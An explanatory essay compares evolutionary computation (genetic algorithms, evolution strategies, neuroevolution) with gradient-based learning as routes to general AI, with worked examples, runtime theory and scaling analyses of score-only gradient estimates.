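# Evolutionary computation and genetic algorithms as routes to general AI: how they scale and how they compare with gradient-based learning

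## Evolutionary search and gradient learning: what each does

Evolutionary computation is a family of problem-solving methods modelled on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives each one a score (its fitness), discards the poor ones, makes new candidates by copying the good ones with random changes, and repeats the cycle. A candidate can be almost anything a computer can store and score, such as the shape of a wing, a timetable, a computer program or the connection strengths of a neural network. The best-known method is the genetic algorithm (GA), which encodes each candidate as a string of symbols and usually mixes two parents to make a child.

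Most current AI systems are instead neural networks trained by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a slight change in each adjustable number in the network would affect the error, then moves all the numbers at once in the direction that reduces it.

People have hoped to reach machine intelligence through evolution for nearly as long as computers have existed. Turing coined the phrase "genetic or evolutionary search" in 1948, according to *Intelligent Computing* (2022), and by 1962 Bremermann had run computer experiments on optimization by evolution and recombination. *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) groups evolutionary computation with neural networks as "bottom-up" routes to AI, in which people write only simple rules and hope that complex behaviour emerges from them. Both routes have a precedent in nature, since evolution produced human brains,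 which learn.

Here, human-level AI, or general AI, means a single system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as a competent adult working in each field, and can learn unfamiliar tasks as such a person would. A system that only plays one game superbly or only designs excellent antennas does not qualify. A system can meet this definition regardless of how it was built.

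### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Suppose a genetic algorithm must find the string of ten bits with the most ones. This problem is easy to solve without a genetic algorithm, so it is easy to check what the algorithm is doing. Fitness is the number of ones, and the population has four random strings.

| String | Fitness | Expected number of picks as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0010010010 | 3 | 0.75 |
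| B: 1101101110 | 7 | 1.75 |
| C: 0100000100 | 2 | 0.50 |
| D: 0011010100 | 4 | 1.00 |

The fitness scores total 16 and average 4. To select strings, the program spins a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its fitness, so B has 7/16 of the wheel. Suppose four spins land on B and D, then on B and A, so C leaves no offspring. Luck matters a good deal in a population this small, since four spins have a 10 per cent chance of missing B altogether.

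The next step is crossover, in which two parents swap everything after a randomly chosen point. Each pair crosses with a fixed probability, say 0.7. B and D swap after the fourth bit and produce 1101010100, with fitness 5, and 0011101110, with fitness 6. B and A happen not to cross, so their children are copies of them.

Mutation then flips each bit with a small probability. Mitchell gives 0.001 as a fairly typical rate, at which a flip occurs in about one generation out of 25 when the population has forty bits in total. Suppose one occurs in this generation and changes the first bit of the copy of B. The copy becomes 0101101110, and its fitness drops to 6.

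The new population scores 5, 6, 6 and 3. Average fitness has risen from 4 to 5, but the best score has fallen from 7 to 6. The same happens in Mitchell's eight-bit worked example, where the average rises from 12/4 to 14/4 and the best string is lost. Many practical versions therefore carry the best candidate over unchanged, which is called elitism.

All of the gain came from selection. The four chosen parents averaged 5.25, crossover only moved ones between strings, and mutation turned a one into a zero. But mutation is still necessary, because no string in the starting population has a one in the tenth position, so selection and crossover alone could never reach ten ones. With four strings and a mutation rate of 0.001, a flip in that position would take about 250 generations on average. Real runs use more candidates, partly for this reason. Mitchell gives typical population sizes of 50 to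 1,000 and typical run lengths of 50 to 500 generations or more. A population of 100 over 500 generations requires 50,000 scorings.

### One gradient step

For the other method, take a function of two adjustable numbers that Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, use as their running example:

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

Suppose we want to increase y, as with fitness. (Training a network usually means reducing an error, which only reverses the sign of the step.) At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the three terms are 0.693, 10 and 0.959, so y is 11.652.

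The gradient is the list of rates at which y changes as each parameter changes. A program computes it by recording the intermediate results on the way to y, then working backwards through them using the chain rule of calculus. The parameter x₁ affects y through the logarithm, at a rate of 1/x₁ = 0.5, and through the product, at a rate of x₂ = 5, for a total of 5.5. The parameter x₂ affects y through the product, at a rate of x₁ = 2, and through the sine, at a rate of −cos(5) = −0.284, for a total of 1.716. The gradient is therefore (5.5, 1.716).

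One step then moves each parameter by a small multiple of its entry in the gradient. With a multiple of 0.01, the new point is (2.055, 5.017), where y is 11.984. The gain of 0.332 matches the estimate from the gradient, 0.01 × (5.5² + 1.716²). The step involved no randomness, and it moved both parameters in the right direction at once, each in proportion to its effect on y.

### What one evaluation returns

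Each scoring of a ten-bit string returned a single whole number between 0 and 10, which is at most about three and a half bits of information. It did not show which positions were wrong. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives an example in which a 200-bit string encodes 100 moves of a robot through a maze, and fitness depends on how far from the exit the robot ends up. If the robot takes a fatal turn at the twelfth move, the whole string scores poorly, and the score does not show that the first eleven moves were good.

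A gradient evaluation returns the score and its derivative with respect to each parameter. Those derivatives can also be approximated from scores alone, by nudging one parameter at a time and scoring again. This takes three evaluations for the two-parameter function and about n for n parameters. Baydin and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using the approach in machine learning, where n can run to billions. They report that working backwards avoids the problem, computing the full gradient with less than six times the computation of one function evaluation, and typically two to three times. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) states the general result, called the "cheap gradient principle", that this ratio has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of parameters.

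Backpropagation needs access to every intermediate step between the parameters and the score, and it must either store the intermediate values or recompute them on the way back. The steps must also have useful slopes. The ten-bit string has none, because a bit cannot change by a small amount. There is also no slope to follow when the score comes from a physical experiment, a person's verdict or a program that either runs or crashes. Even where a gradient exists, it gives only the uphill direction at the current point and no information about higher peaks elsewhere. A population can sample several regions at once, though it is not guaranteed to find a higher peak either.

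Researchers in evolutionary computation have long drawn roughly this boundary. In *Evolutionary Computing*, Eiben and Schoenauer warn against trying to compete with good numerical methods on problems with continuous parameters. They recommend evolution where the function is too irregular for those methods to apply, or has so many peaks that they fail. They add that in most real-world problems, scoring candidates takes 99 per cent of the computation. A method that learns little from each score needs more of them, and its computing time grows almost in proportion.

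### The branches of evolutionary computation

Three research groups arrived at versions of the idea separately in the 1960s, and the names they chose still divide the field.

Evolution strategies (ES) are for problems whose parameters are real numbers. Rechenberg introduced them in Germany in the 1960s to optimize devices such as airfoils, and Schwefel developed them further. In the earliest version, one parent produced one child, a copy of itself with random changes. The modern form used on neural networks keeps a single centre point and moves it towards the random perturbations that scored well. Scaling was an issue from the start. According to *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies*, the first of three questions Schwefel's adviser set him for his 1965 diploma thesis was whether the evolution strategy beats classical optimization when there are many variables.

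In the United States, Fogel, Owens and Walsh published evolutionary programming in 1966. They used mutation alone to evolve finite-state machines, which switch between a fixed set of states in response to inputs. Holland invented genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan in the same decade. He was more interested in a formal account of how adaptation works in nature than in engineering, and crossover was central to his version. Genetic programming, a later method that Koza promoted from the early 1990s, uses the same general ideas to evolve computer programs. It usually stores each program as a tree of operations so that crossover can swap whole branches.

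The groups disagreed for years about crossover. Genetic algorithm researchers thought it essential, while those who worked on evolution strategies and evolutionary programming did without it and later claimed that it could do harm. Eiben and Schoenauer describe the eventual consensus as "problem-dependent", meaning that crossover helps when swapping parts of two solutions makes sense for the problem.

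Neuroevolution is any use of evolution to set the weights of a neural network (the strengths of the connections between its units) or to choose the network's structure. The term refers to what is evolved, so it applies across these branches, whether the method is a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy.

### How gradient methods train current AI

Backpropagation is the backward calculation above, applied to a neural network. The network turns an input into an output, and the program measures the error. It then uses the chain rule to work back through the layers and calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. Researchers reinvented the method several times. It became popular mainly through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which showed that units in the middle of a network came to represent useful features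 of the task, even though nobody had specified correct values for them.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The text itself contains the correct answer to every prediction, so pretraining produces plenty of errors, and backpropagation can use each one to improve the model. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on something narrower, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems.

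Some fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards without being told the correct action. The usual methods still rely on gradients, although learning from a score makes them look much closer to evolution. The program records the system's actions, and backpropagation computes how to change the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. This requires the gradient of the network's action probabilities, but not of the environment's response to those actions.

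Evolution can tackle the same tasks by treating the whole behaviour, or policy, as one candidate. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* lists the drawbacks. One is the number of possible policies, which is mⁿ when there are m possible actions in each of n situations. A game with four actions and six situations has 4,096 policies, and one with four actions and 250 situations has about 10¹⁵⁰. This count overstates the difficulty, because no sensible search tries every policy. Their objection that evolution wastes experience is stronger. If an agent moves left in some situation and does badly as a result, a method that learns after every action can learn from the mistake immediately. An evolutionary method waits until the agent has finished, scores the policy as a whole, and removes the bad move only indirectly, as policies containing it die out. Poole and Mackworth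 grant that evolution sometimes finds creative solutions that other methods miss.

### Three proposals for reaching human-level AI

The claim that evolution could produce human-level AI may refer to any of three projects, which differ in what they evolve, the resources they require and the evidence that would support them.

One route is to rerun natural evolution in simulation. Its builders would fill a simulated world with simple organisms that reproduce and compete, then wait for intelligence to evolve. This is attractive because natural evolution has already produced intelligence once, although a single success doesn't show how often a rerun would do the same. Unlike in an ordinary genetic algorithm, nobody writes down the fitness function. As Mitchell points out, an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it, so the standard shifts as the population changes. Good evidence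 for this route would be a simulated world that kept producing more capable creatures without people supplying each new challenge, which is the aim of research on open-ended evolution. It would also have to include a credible estimate that the full run needs a feasible amount of computation.

A much more modest project is to train a network's weights by evolution in place of backpropagation, while people still design the network and choose the task. Researchers can test this directly by training the same network on the same task with both methods, giving each the same amount of computation. They need to repeat the comparison on larger and larger networks, because the two methods may perform alike at a thousand weights and diverge at a billion. Evolving a network from random weights is also a different achievement from adjusting a pretrained one, in which gradient descent has already done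 most of the training.

Evolution can also be used to search over programs, network architectures or learning rules. Each design then learns in whatever way suits it, usually by gradients. This learning forms an inner loop, and evolution forms an outer loop that changes the design between training runs. Evidence for this approach would be an evolved design that beats the best human one after equal training and keeps its lead at larger scale. The evolved design should also beat random samples from the same set of possible designs, since otherwise its success may be due to the people who chose the set. A fair estimate of the compute used must include the training of every discarded design.

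Mitchell's textbook already had separate headings for evolving weights, architectures, learning rules and programs, but arguments about AI often conflate them. An evolved architecture that learns by backpropagation is evidence that evolution can design networks, but it does not show whether evolution can train their weights. Likewise, evolution might need far too much computation to set a billion weights and still be a good way to choose among a few dozen design options, where there is little to vary and often no gradient to follow.

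## How the cost of a genetic algorithm grows with the size of the problem

Strings longer than the ten-bit example take more work to search. Scaling here means how the average number of fitness evaluations a method needs to find the best string grows with the string's length, n. If that number grows in proportion to n², doubling the length quadruples the evaluations, which a faster computer can handle. If it grows like 2ⁿ, every additional bit doubles the evaluations, and no computer could finish the search for a string of a few hundred bits.

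### An easy problem and an impossible one

Theorists usually start with the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child. It begins with a random string of bits. In each round it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the string, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. It doesn't use crossover. The task of maximizing the number of ones in the string is called OneMax.

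*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short argument for the running time. Suppose s bits are still wrong. One way to improve is to flip one of them and no other bit. For each wrong bit, the probability of this is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, because the bit flips with probability 1/n and the other n − 1 bits all stay unchanged with probability at least 1/e. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/s rounds. This bound is five or six rounds when half the bits are wrong, but it rises to en rounds for the last wrong bit, or about 272 when n is 100. Adding the bounds for every value of s gives a total of roughly e·n·ln n rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm.

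*Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more exact formula, which subtracts about 1.89n from this and adds some small terms. For 100 bits, the result is about 1,070 evaluations. A larger population doesn't improve the growth rate. According to *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011), every algorithm that relies on mutation alone, at the usual rate of 1/n, needs about e·n·ln n evaluations once the string is long enough. Flipping each bit in turn and keeping the improvements would be faster, solving the 100-bit problem in 101 evaluations.

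In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, the fitness function gives one particular string a score of 1 and every other string a score of 0. The (1+1) algorithm needs about 1.58 × 2ⁿ evaluations to find that string, a result that *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) credits to Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer.

| Bits | Evaluations on OneMax | Evaluations on the needle problem |
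|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 1,070 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 16,900 | 2 × 10³⁰¹ |
| 10,000 | 231,000 | 3 × 10³⁰¹⁰ |

At a billion evaluations per second, the 100-bit needle problem would take more than 60 trillion years. Both problems have the same number of possible strings, so the size of the search space cannot explain the difference. On OneMax, every correct bit raises the score whatever the other bits are, so the algorithm can collect them one at a time, whereas on the needle problem a string with 99 correct bits scores the same as one with none.

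Most problems lie in between. Suppose the search has reached a string of n bits that every small change makes worse, and the nearest improvement requires k particular bits to flip together. Finding that improvement takes about e·nᵏ rounds. With 100 bits, that is 27,000 rounds when k is two and 2.7 million when k is three. One such step can therefore stall an evolutionary search on a problem that is otherwise easy.

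### No free lunch

No other method does much better on the needle problem. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, any method that never tests the same string twice needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 evaluations on average, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains. The (1+1) algorithm needs about three times as many because it often retests strings.

Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness function on a finite set of candidates. If every function is equally likely, the scores seen so far carry no information about the untested candidates, so no method can use them to improve its search.

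Evolution and gradient descent may still differ on the tasks people care about, because almost every function in that average is patternless. Writing one down for 100-bit strings would take a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* gives more weight to functions with short descriptions, and under that weighting some methods do beat others. A function with a short description can still be hard to optimise, though. A needle function is an example, since it takes only 100 bits to say where the needle is. The theorems show that a method must suit the structure of its problems to do better than blind search, but they don't show which method suits which problems.

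### Crossover and the Royal Road

Holland described the structure that suits genetic algorithms in terms of schemas, which are templates with wild cards. The schema 11********, for example, covers every ten-bit string that begins with two ones. Each ten-bit string belongs to 1,024 schemas, so scoring one string provides a little evidence about all of them. Holland called this implicit parallelism.

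His schema theorem puts a lower limit on the number of strings matching a given schema that we should expect in the next generation:

m × (f / F) × (1 − c·d/(L − 1)) × (1 − u)ᵒ

Here m is the number of strings that currently match the schema, f is their average fitness, and F is the average fitness of the whole population. The other factors account for crossover and mutation disrupting the schema. Crossover happens with probability c and may cut a string of length L anywhere along the distance d between the schema's first and last fixed positions. Mutation flips each of the schema's o fixed bits with probability u.

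In the population of four strings used earlier, only B begins with two ones. Selection alone gave B 1.75 expected copies. At the crossover and mutation rates used there, the theorem guarantees at least 1.61 expected copies of the schema with ones in the first two positions. B is also the only string with ones in the first and ninth positions. The schema with ones in those positions has the same fitness, but crossover is much more likely to break it up, so the guarantee falls to 0.66. Short schemas with above-average fitness therefore tend to spread.

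The schema theorem covers only one generation, and it doesn't show that combining good schemas produces better ones. That further claim is Holland's building-block hypothesis, according to which genetic algorithms work well when crossover can join short, fit schemas into longer, fitter ones.

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, tested the hypothesis on a problem that should have suited genetic algorithms well. Their "Royal Road" function scores strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns eight points if all its bits are ones, and no points otherwise. They expected the genetic algorithm to find separate blocks in separate strings and join them by crossover, and they expected hill climbers, which alter a single string one bit at a time, to do badly.

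The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average over 200 runs. Two of the hill climbers never found the solution within 256,000 evaluations. The third, random-mutation hill climbing, needed only 6,179. It flips one random bit and keeps the result unless the score falls, so it is closely related to the (1+1) algorithm.

Random-mutation hill climbing, the successful method, differed from the other two hill climbers in accepting changes that left the score the same. Most single flips inside an unfinished block don't affect the score, so a method that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck. Random-mutation hill climbing keeps flipping bits until it happens to complete the block, and then rejects any flip that would break it.

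The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of "hitchhiking". When one string completed a block, its descendants soon took over the population, and they also inherited the rest of that string, including zeros in the unfinished blocks. This left little variety for crossover to combine.

Mitchell and colleagues also worked out that the hill climber needs roughly 2ᴷ × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) evaluations for N blocks of K bits each. With a small correction for short blocks, this formula predicts 6,549 evaluations for the Royal Road, close to the measured figure. The number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of blocks, but it roughly doubles with each bit added to the block length. Eight blocks of 20 bits would take over 20 million evaluations, because the score doesn't reward partial progress within a block, which makes the search there a small needle-in-a-haystack problem.

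They then analysed an idealized genetic algorithm that knows in advance which blocks to look for. It draws random strings and instantly copies any new complete block into a saved string. It needs about 2ᴷ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) evaluations, or about 700 on the Royal Road, which makes it N times faster than the hill climber. This speedup is the most that crossover could contribute here, and the number of evaluations needed to find each block still grows exponentially with K.

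### When recombination does help

A real genetic algorithm can approach the ideal only by balancing conflicting demands. Selection must be gentle enough to keep the variety needed to sample every block independently, but strong enough to preserve the blocks already found. Mitchell and colleagues designed a second function with these demands in mind, using 128 bits and smaller rewards for progress. The genetic algorithm reached the second and third of its four levels much faster than the hill climber, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations. In a later summary, *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest concluded that the building-block hypothesis was not enough to predict when a genetic algorithm would win.

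Baluja and Caruana got a similarly disappointing result, described in Baluja's *Genetic Algorithms and Explicit Search Statistics* (1996). Hill climbing and another simple method performed about as well as genetic algorithms on a problem designed to favour crossover.

*Where Genetic Algorithms excel*, by Baum, Boneh and Garrett, reports a better result for recombination. They studied a family of problems, related to the game Mastermind, in which the score is the sum of separate contributions from each position. Their genetic algorithm, Culling, solved these problems efficiently and tolerated a great deal of noise in the scores. On a noisy version it beat every competitor they knew of, and they knew of no earlier problem on which a genetic method had done so. But standard genetic algorithms performed much worse than hill climbing on the same problems.

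Noise should favour a population, because a hill climber that compares two strings can easily keep the wrong one when the scores are unreliable. If a program discards the low scorers from a large population, the errors partly cancel out, and each position tends to be correct in slightly more of the survivors. Crossover can then mix the survivors without doing harm, since no position depends on another. Joining blocks is thus only one possible advantage of a population, and Prügel-Bennett's *Benefits of a Population* lists it as the first of five.

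### Information gained per generation

In 1999 David MacKay estimated that sexual recombination has a very large advantage over mutation alone. His model is OneMax with a population. Each organism has G genes, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half survives in each generation. The population gains up to roughly one bit of information per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination.

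Suppose each member of a population has 10,000 genes, about half of them good. The number of good genes per individual then averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half of the population averages about 40 above the mean. An asexual population can make this gain once, but its members are then increasingly copies of a few winners, and it must wait for new mutations. In a sexual population, reshuffling the survivors' genes restores much of the spread, so the next round of selection gains nearly as much. Getting close to 10,000 good genes takes a couple of hundred generations with sex, compared with about 5,000 at a gain of one good gene per generation.

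However, a program has to run every evaluation, and each generation contains many of them. With 1,000 individuals, 200 generations require 200,000 evaluations, not far below the 231,000 that the (1+1) algorithm needs for 10,000 bits. In nature, a whole generation lives and dies at the same time, but a computer gets the same benefit only if it can run the evaluations in parallel.

MacKay's estimate also assumes that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the others. When genes interact, shuffling them breaks up good combinations. Researchers disagree about whether the estimate applies to real organisms. An online post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, argued for a limit of about one bit per generation even with sexual reproduction. Its author later added that a simple simulation of a sexual population did not match the result.

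Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved much more generally that the information gained in a generation cannot exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies, or twice that when selection acts on both parents. They also found that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each gene. The rate therefore depends on the population and on how its genes affect fitness, so there is no universal limit of one bit per generation.

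### Functions that selection cannot find

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, moves from particular puzzles such as OneMax and the Royal Road to the broader question of which kinds of mechanism can evolve with realistic populations in realistic times. He treats an organism as a function that takes n yes-or-no conditions and produces a yes-or-no response, and supposes that some ideal function gives the best response in every case. Performance is the correlation between the organism's responses and the ideal ones, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for responses no better than chance.

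In Valiant's model of evolution, each generation tests a limited number of mutants on a limited number of experiences. It then moves to a clearly better mutant if there is one, and otherwise to one that is about as good. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, while the population, generations and experiences all grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, n. These quantities can also grow with the required accuracy, within a similar limit.

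Some useful functions pass the test. One is a rule that responds only when every condition on a certain list is present, which passes if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Mutations add a condition to the list, remove one or swap one for another, which gives about n² mutants to try. Evolution may pick up a wrong condition and discard it later, because even an irrelevant condition can reduce errors. For example, if the correct list has three conditions, an organism that starts with an empty list always responds and is wrong seven times out of eight. Adding a condition that is not among the three reduces the errors to one in two.

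Parity functions cannot be evolved efficiently. A parity function counts how many conditions in some hidden subset are present and responds if the number is odd. When all inputs are equally common, any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of them. A guess that includes all the right conditions except one therefore has a performance of zero, the same as a guess that includes none of them. With 100 conditions, this is a needle problem with 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. Valiant shows that no other representation of the function avoids the difficulty.

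But parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives one equation about which conditions are in the subset, and slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to identify the subset. The organism's experience contains this information, but evolution loses it by adding up the results into a single score.

Feldman later showed that this restriction exactly defines what can evolve in Valiant's model. The evolvable classes are those that a learner can learn using "correlational statistical queries". *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* explains that such a learner may only propose a hypothesis and ask how well it performs.

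Parity is an unnatural function, and Valiant says his theory predicts that nothing in biology should depend on evolving it. Other limits affect more ordinary functions. Kanade (2011) reports in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* that Feldman also showed that no evolutionary mechanism can do even slightly better than chance on all linear separators if it has to work for every distribution of inputs. A linear separator adds up weighted evidence and responds when the total passes a threshold. Ordinary algorithms can learn linear separators from examples for every distribution, so evolution is weaker in this respect on one of the simplest functions in machine learning, though it may still succeed on particular distributions.

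The same limit applies in part to gradient descent. When a training program averages the gradient over many examples, each entry in the gradient is a statistic about those examples. Kearns had already proved that no method limited to approximate statistics of this kind can learn parity efficiently, and Valiant's result about parity relies on that proof. So gradient descent that uses large averages, computed to limited precision, can't learn parity efficiently either. The proof doesn't cover updates made from one example at a time, so a gradient method that uses them might still learn parity, but this doesn't show that an ordinary neural network would.

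### From bit strings to behaviour

These results are exact because the problems are so simple. They need careful adjustment before they can be applied to a system that has to see, plan or hold a conversation, and some of the adjustments favour genetic algorithms while others favour gradient-based learning.

The OneMax and needle results give the time to reach a single best string, but a useful system only has to be good enough, and finding one can take far less time. If 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings are acceptable and the score gives no guidance towards them, blind search takes about 2²⁰ tries, or a million. Neural networks have many equivalent solutions, since swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. But nobody knows what fraction of possible networks would behave intelligently, so we can't use this argument to estimate the search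 time for general AI.

A fitness function can also give partial credit for behaviour. Valiant notes that practical evolutionary algorithms often work on functions with real-valued outputs, which provide more feedback than yes-or-no outputs. A network's weights are also real numbers, and the computation needed to evolve them depends on how many there are and how many affect its behaviour.

Intermediate goals may be the most important difference. If the Royal Road function rewarded only the complete string of 64 ones, random search would need about 2⁶⁴ evaluations, or 2 × 10¹⁹. Rewarding each block reduces this to about 6,000 for the best hill climber. Valiant suggests that natural evolution also proceeds through a long series of targets, each made evolvable by the environment and what has already evolved. This plausibly explains how complex organisms could arise without an exponential search,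 but it gives no way to calculate how often a suitable series would occur. Experiments with digital organisms can test this on a small scale, but in most engineering projects people supply the intermediate goals, and the evaluation count leaves out their work.

The limits on evolvability also apply only to functions that selection builds in directly. Evolution can produce an animal that learns from each experience separately during its life. People can find a hidden parity function by solving equations, although no process in Valiant's model could reliably have evolved that function in them. An evolutionary route to general AI could avoid the limits in the same way, by evolving a system that learns such functions.

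## The price of learning from scores alone

The modern evolution strategy searches over real-valued parameters by changing all of them slightly and measuring how much the score changes. A little algebra shows how much computation this takes compared with backpropagation.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The version described here is the one that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used at OpenAI. It keeps one centre point, θ, which is a list of d parameters. In each round the program makes N copies of the centre, adds noise to every parameter of every copy, and scores the copies. The noise in copy i is σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of d independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. If F is the score, the estimated gradient is

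(1/(Nσ)) × the sum over all copies of F(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ

and the program moves the centre a small step in that direction. Each perturbation counts in proportion to its copy's score. Practical versions also remove whatever the scores have in common, which would only add noise. They subtract the average score, or they use mirrored pairs, with one copy at θ + σε and one at θ − σε, and weight ε by the difference between the two scores.

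The two-parameter function from the first section has a gradient of (5.5, 1.716) at the point (2, 5). Suppose σ is 0.01 and the program draws two perturbations, ε = (1.0, 0.5) and ε = (0.3, −1.4), each with its mirror image. The first pair scores 11.716 and 11.589, which gives a slope of 6.36 along the first perturbation. The second pair scores 11.644 and 11.659, which gives a slope of −0.75 along the second. Multiplying each perturbation by its slope and averaging the results gives (3.07, 2.12), which points about 17 degrees away from the true gradient.

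That took four scorings, and nudging the parameters one at a time would have given a nearly exact answer in three. Random perturbations are useful when there are many parameters, because the program can take a rough step after 30 scorings without waiting for a million.

Strictly, the method follows the gradient of the average of F over the cloud of copies around θ. This average changes smoothly even if F itself jumps, as the number of games won does. But averaging doesn't help when only a tiny region of parameter values scores differently from the rest, because the copies almost always get the same score and so don't show which way to move θ.

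### How far off the estimate is

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures the estimate's accuracy. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Take the simplest case, in which the score is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere. Write |g| for the steepness of that slope and uᵢ for the part of εᵢ that lies along the gradient. Copy i then scores σ|g|uᵢ more than the centre, and the estimate is the average of |g|uᵢεᵢ. Along the gradient, this equals |g| times the average of uᵢ², which is 1 in expectation, so the useful part of the estimate has the right length. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it equals |g| times an average of products of two unrelated random numbers. Those products average zero, but with N samples they leave an error with variance |g|²/N. Each error is small, but there are d − 1 of them, and their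 squares add up. Including the slight variation in the useful part, the expected squared length of the estimate is |g|² × (N + d + 1)/N. The squared cosine is therefore about

N / (N + d + 1)

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, derive the same squared length.

With a million parameters and 1,440 samples, the cosine is about 0.04, an angle of 88 degrees. With 1.5 billion parameters and 30 samples, it is about 0.00014. Raising it to 0.5 at that size would take 500 million samples per step.

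The formula agrees well with measurements by Zhang, Clune and Stanley in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). They trained a network with 3.27 million parameters to recognize handwritten digits and used backpropagation to compute the true gradient for comparison. With 10,000 copies per step, the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient was 3.9 per cent, and reaching 20 per cent took about 274,000 copies. The formula gives the same values if the copies came in mirrored pairs and each pair counts as one sample. If every copy counts separately, it gives 5.5 and 28 per cent.

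By the cheap-gradient principle, backpropagation can compute an exact gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for one run, however large d is. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so a full gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). In the digit experiment, one step of the evolution strategy needed 10,000 forward passes, over 3,000 times as much computation as a step of gradient descent. After 2,000 steps each, the evolution strategy had reached 96.99 per cent accuracy and gradient descent 98.69 per cent.

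### What the error costs

A step at 88 degrees to the gradient can still improve the score. On a perfectly straight slope, sideways movement doesn't change the score, and the centre still climbs as far as the part of the step along the gradient carries it. But real score surfaces curve, and near a good solution most sideways movement lowers the score.

Malladi and colleagues use a standard inequality to put a number on this. For a step of size η, the expected improvement is at least

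η|g|² − ½ × η² × ℓ × (expected squared length of the estimate)

where ℓ is the largest curvature in any direction. An exact gradient has squared length |g|². The evolution strategy's estimate is longer by a factor of (N + d + 1)/N, so the step has to be smaller by that factor to be safe, and the guaranteed improvement shrinks by the same factor. Matching one exact gradient step therefore takes (N + d + 1)/N steps of N scorings each, or N + d + 1 scorings altogether. With a million parameters, that is over 300,000 times the cost of three forward passes. It is also no better than nudging every parameter in turn.

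The number of samples per step, N, hardly affects this total as long as N is much smaller than d, because doubling N halves the number of steps and doubles the computation in each one. Malladi and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned a language model with a fixed budget of 10,000 forward passes. Using 1, 4 or 16 perturbations per step gave accuracies of 65.1, 68.6 and 67.0 per cent on one task and 66.7, 62.3 and 62.8 per cent on another. These differences were well within the variation between runs.

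Other theorists have derived the same dependence on d in different ways. Salimans and colleagues cite Nesterov and Spokoiny's result that the number of steps grows in proportion to d for general problems without smooth scores. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows that no method can avoid this penalty on every problem, even when the function is convex, or shaped like a bowl with no false valleys. In the worst case, a method that uses only scores needs on the order of d/ε² iterations to get within ε of the best value, while one that uses gradients needs about 1/ε².

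That result assumes that the method can score two candidates on the same randomly drawn example. If it can score only one candidate per example, the number of iterations grows at least as fast as d². The difference is large because some examples are harder than others, and comparing two candidates on the same example cancels out that variation. Language models can lose part of this benefit when they write a fresh answer for each scoring. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that subtracting the scores of a mirrored pair then reliably cancels the noise only at small scales.

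### When most directions do not matter

Evolution strategies can fine-tune language models, which would be impossible if these worst cases were typical. In the digit experiment, a squared cosine of 0.0015 implies that each step should make about 1/650 as much progress as an exact gradient step, yet 2,000 steps came within two percentage points of gradient descent. The comparison is loose because gradient descent used noisy gradients from batches of 50 images, but that noise cannot account for a factor of 650.

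The number of parameters can be a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts one number from a list of inputs. Feeding every input in twice doubles the number of parameters without changing the problem, and the evolution strategy solves it in the same number of steps once the noise and the step size are scaled to match. The cosine between the estimated and true gradients does get worse, but the extra error lies in directions where one weight goes up and its duplicate goes down by the same amount, which doesn't change the prediction.

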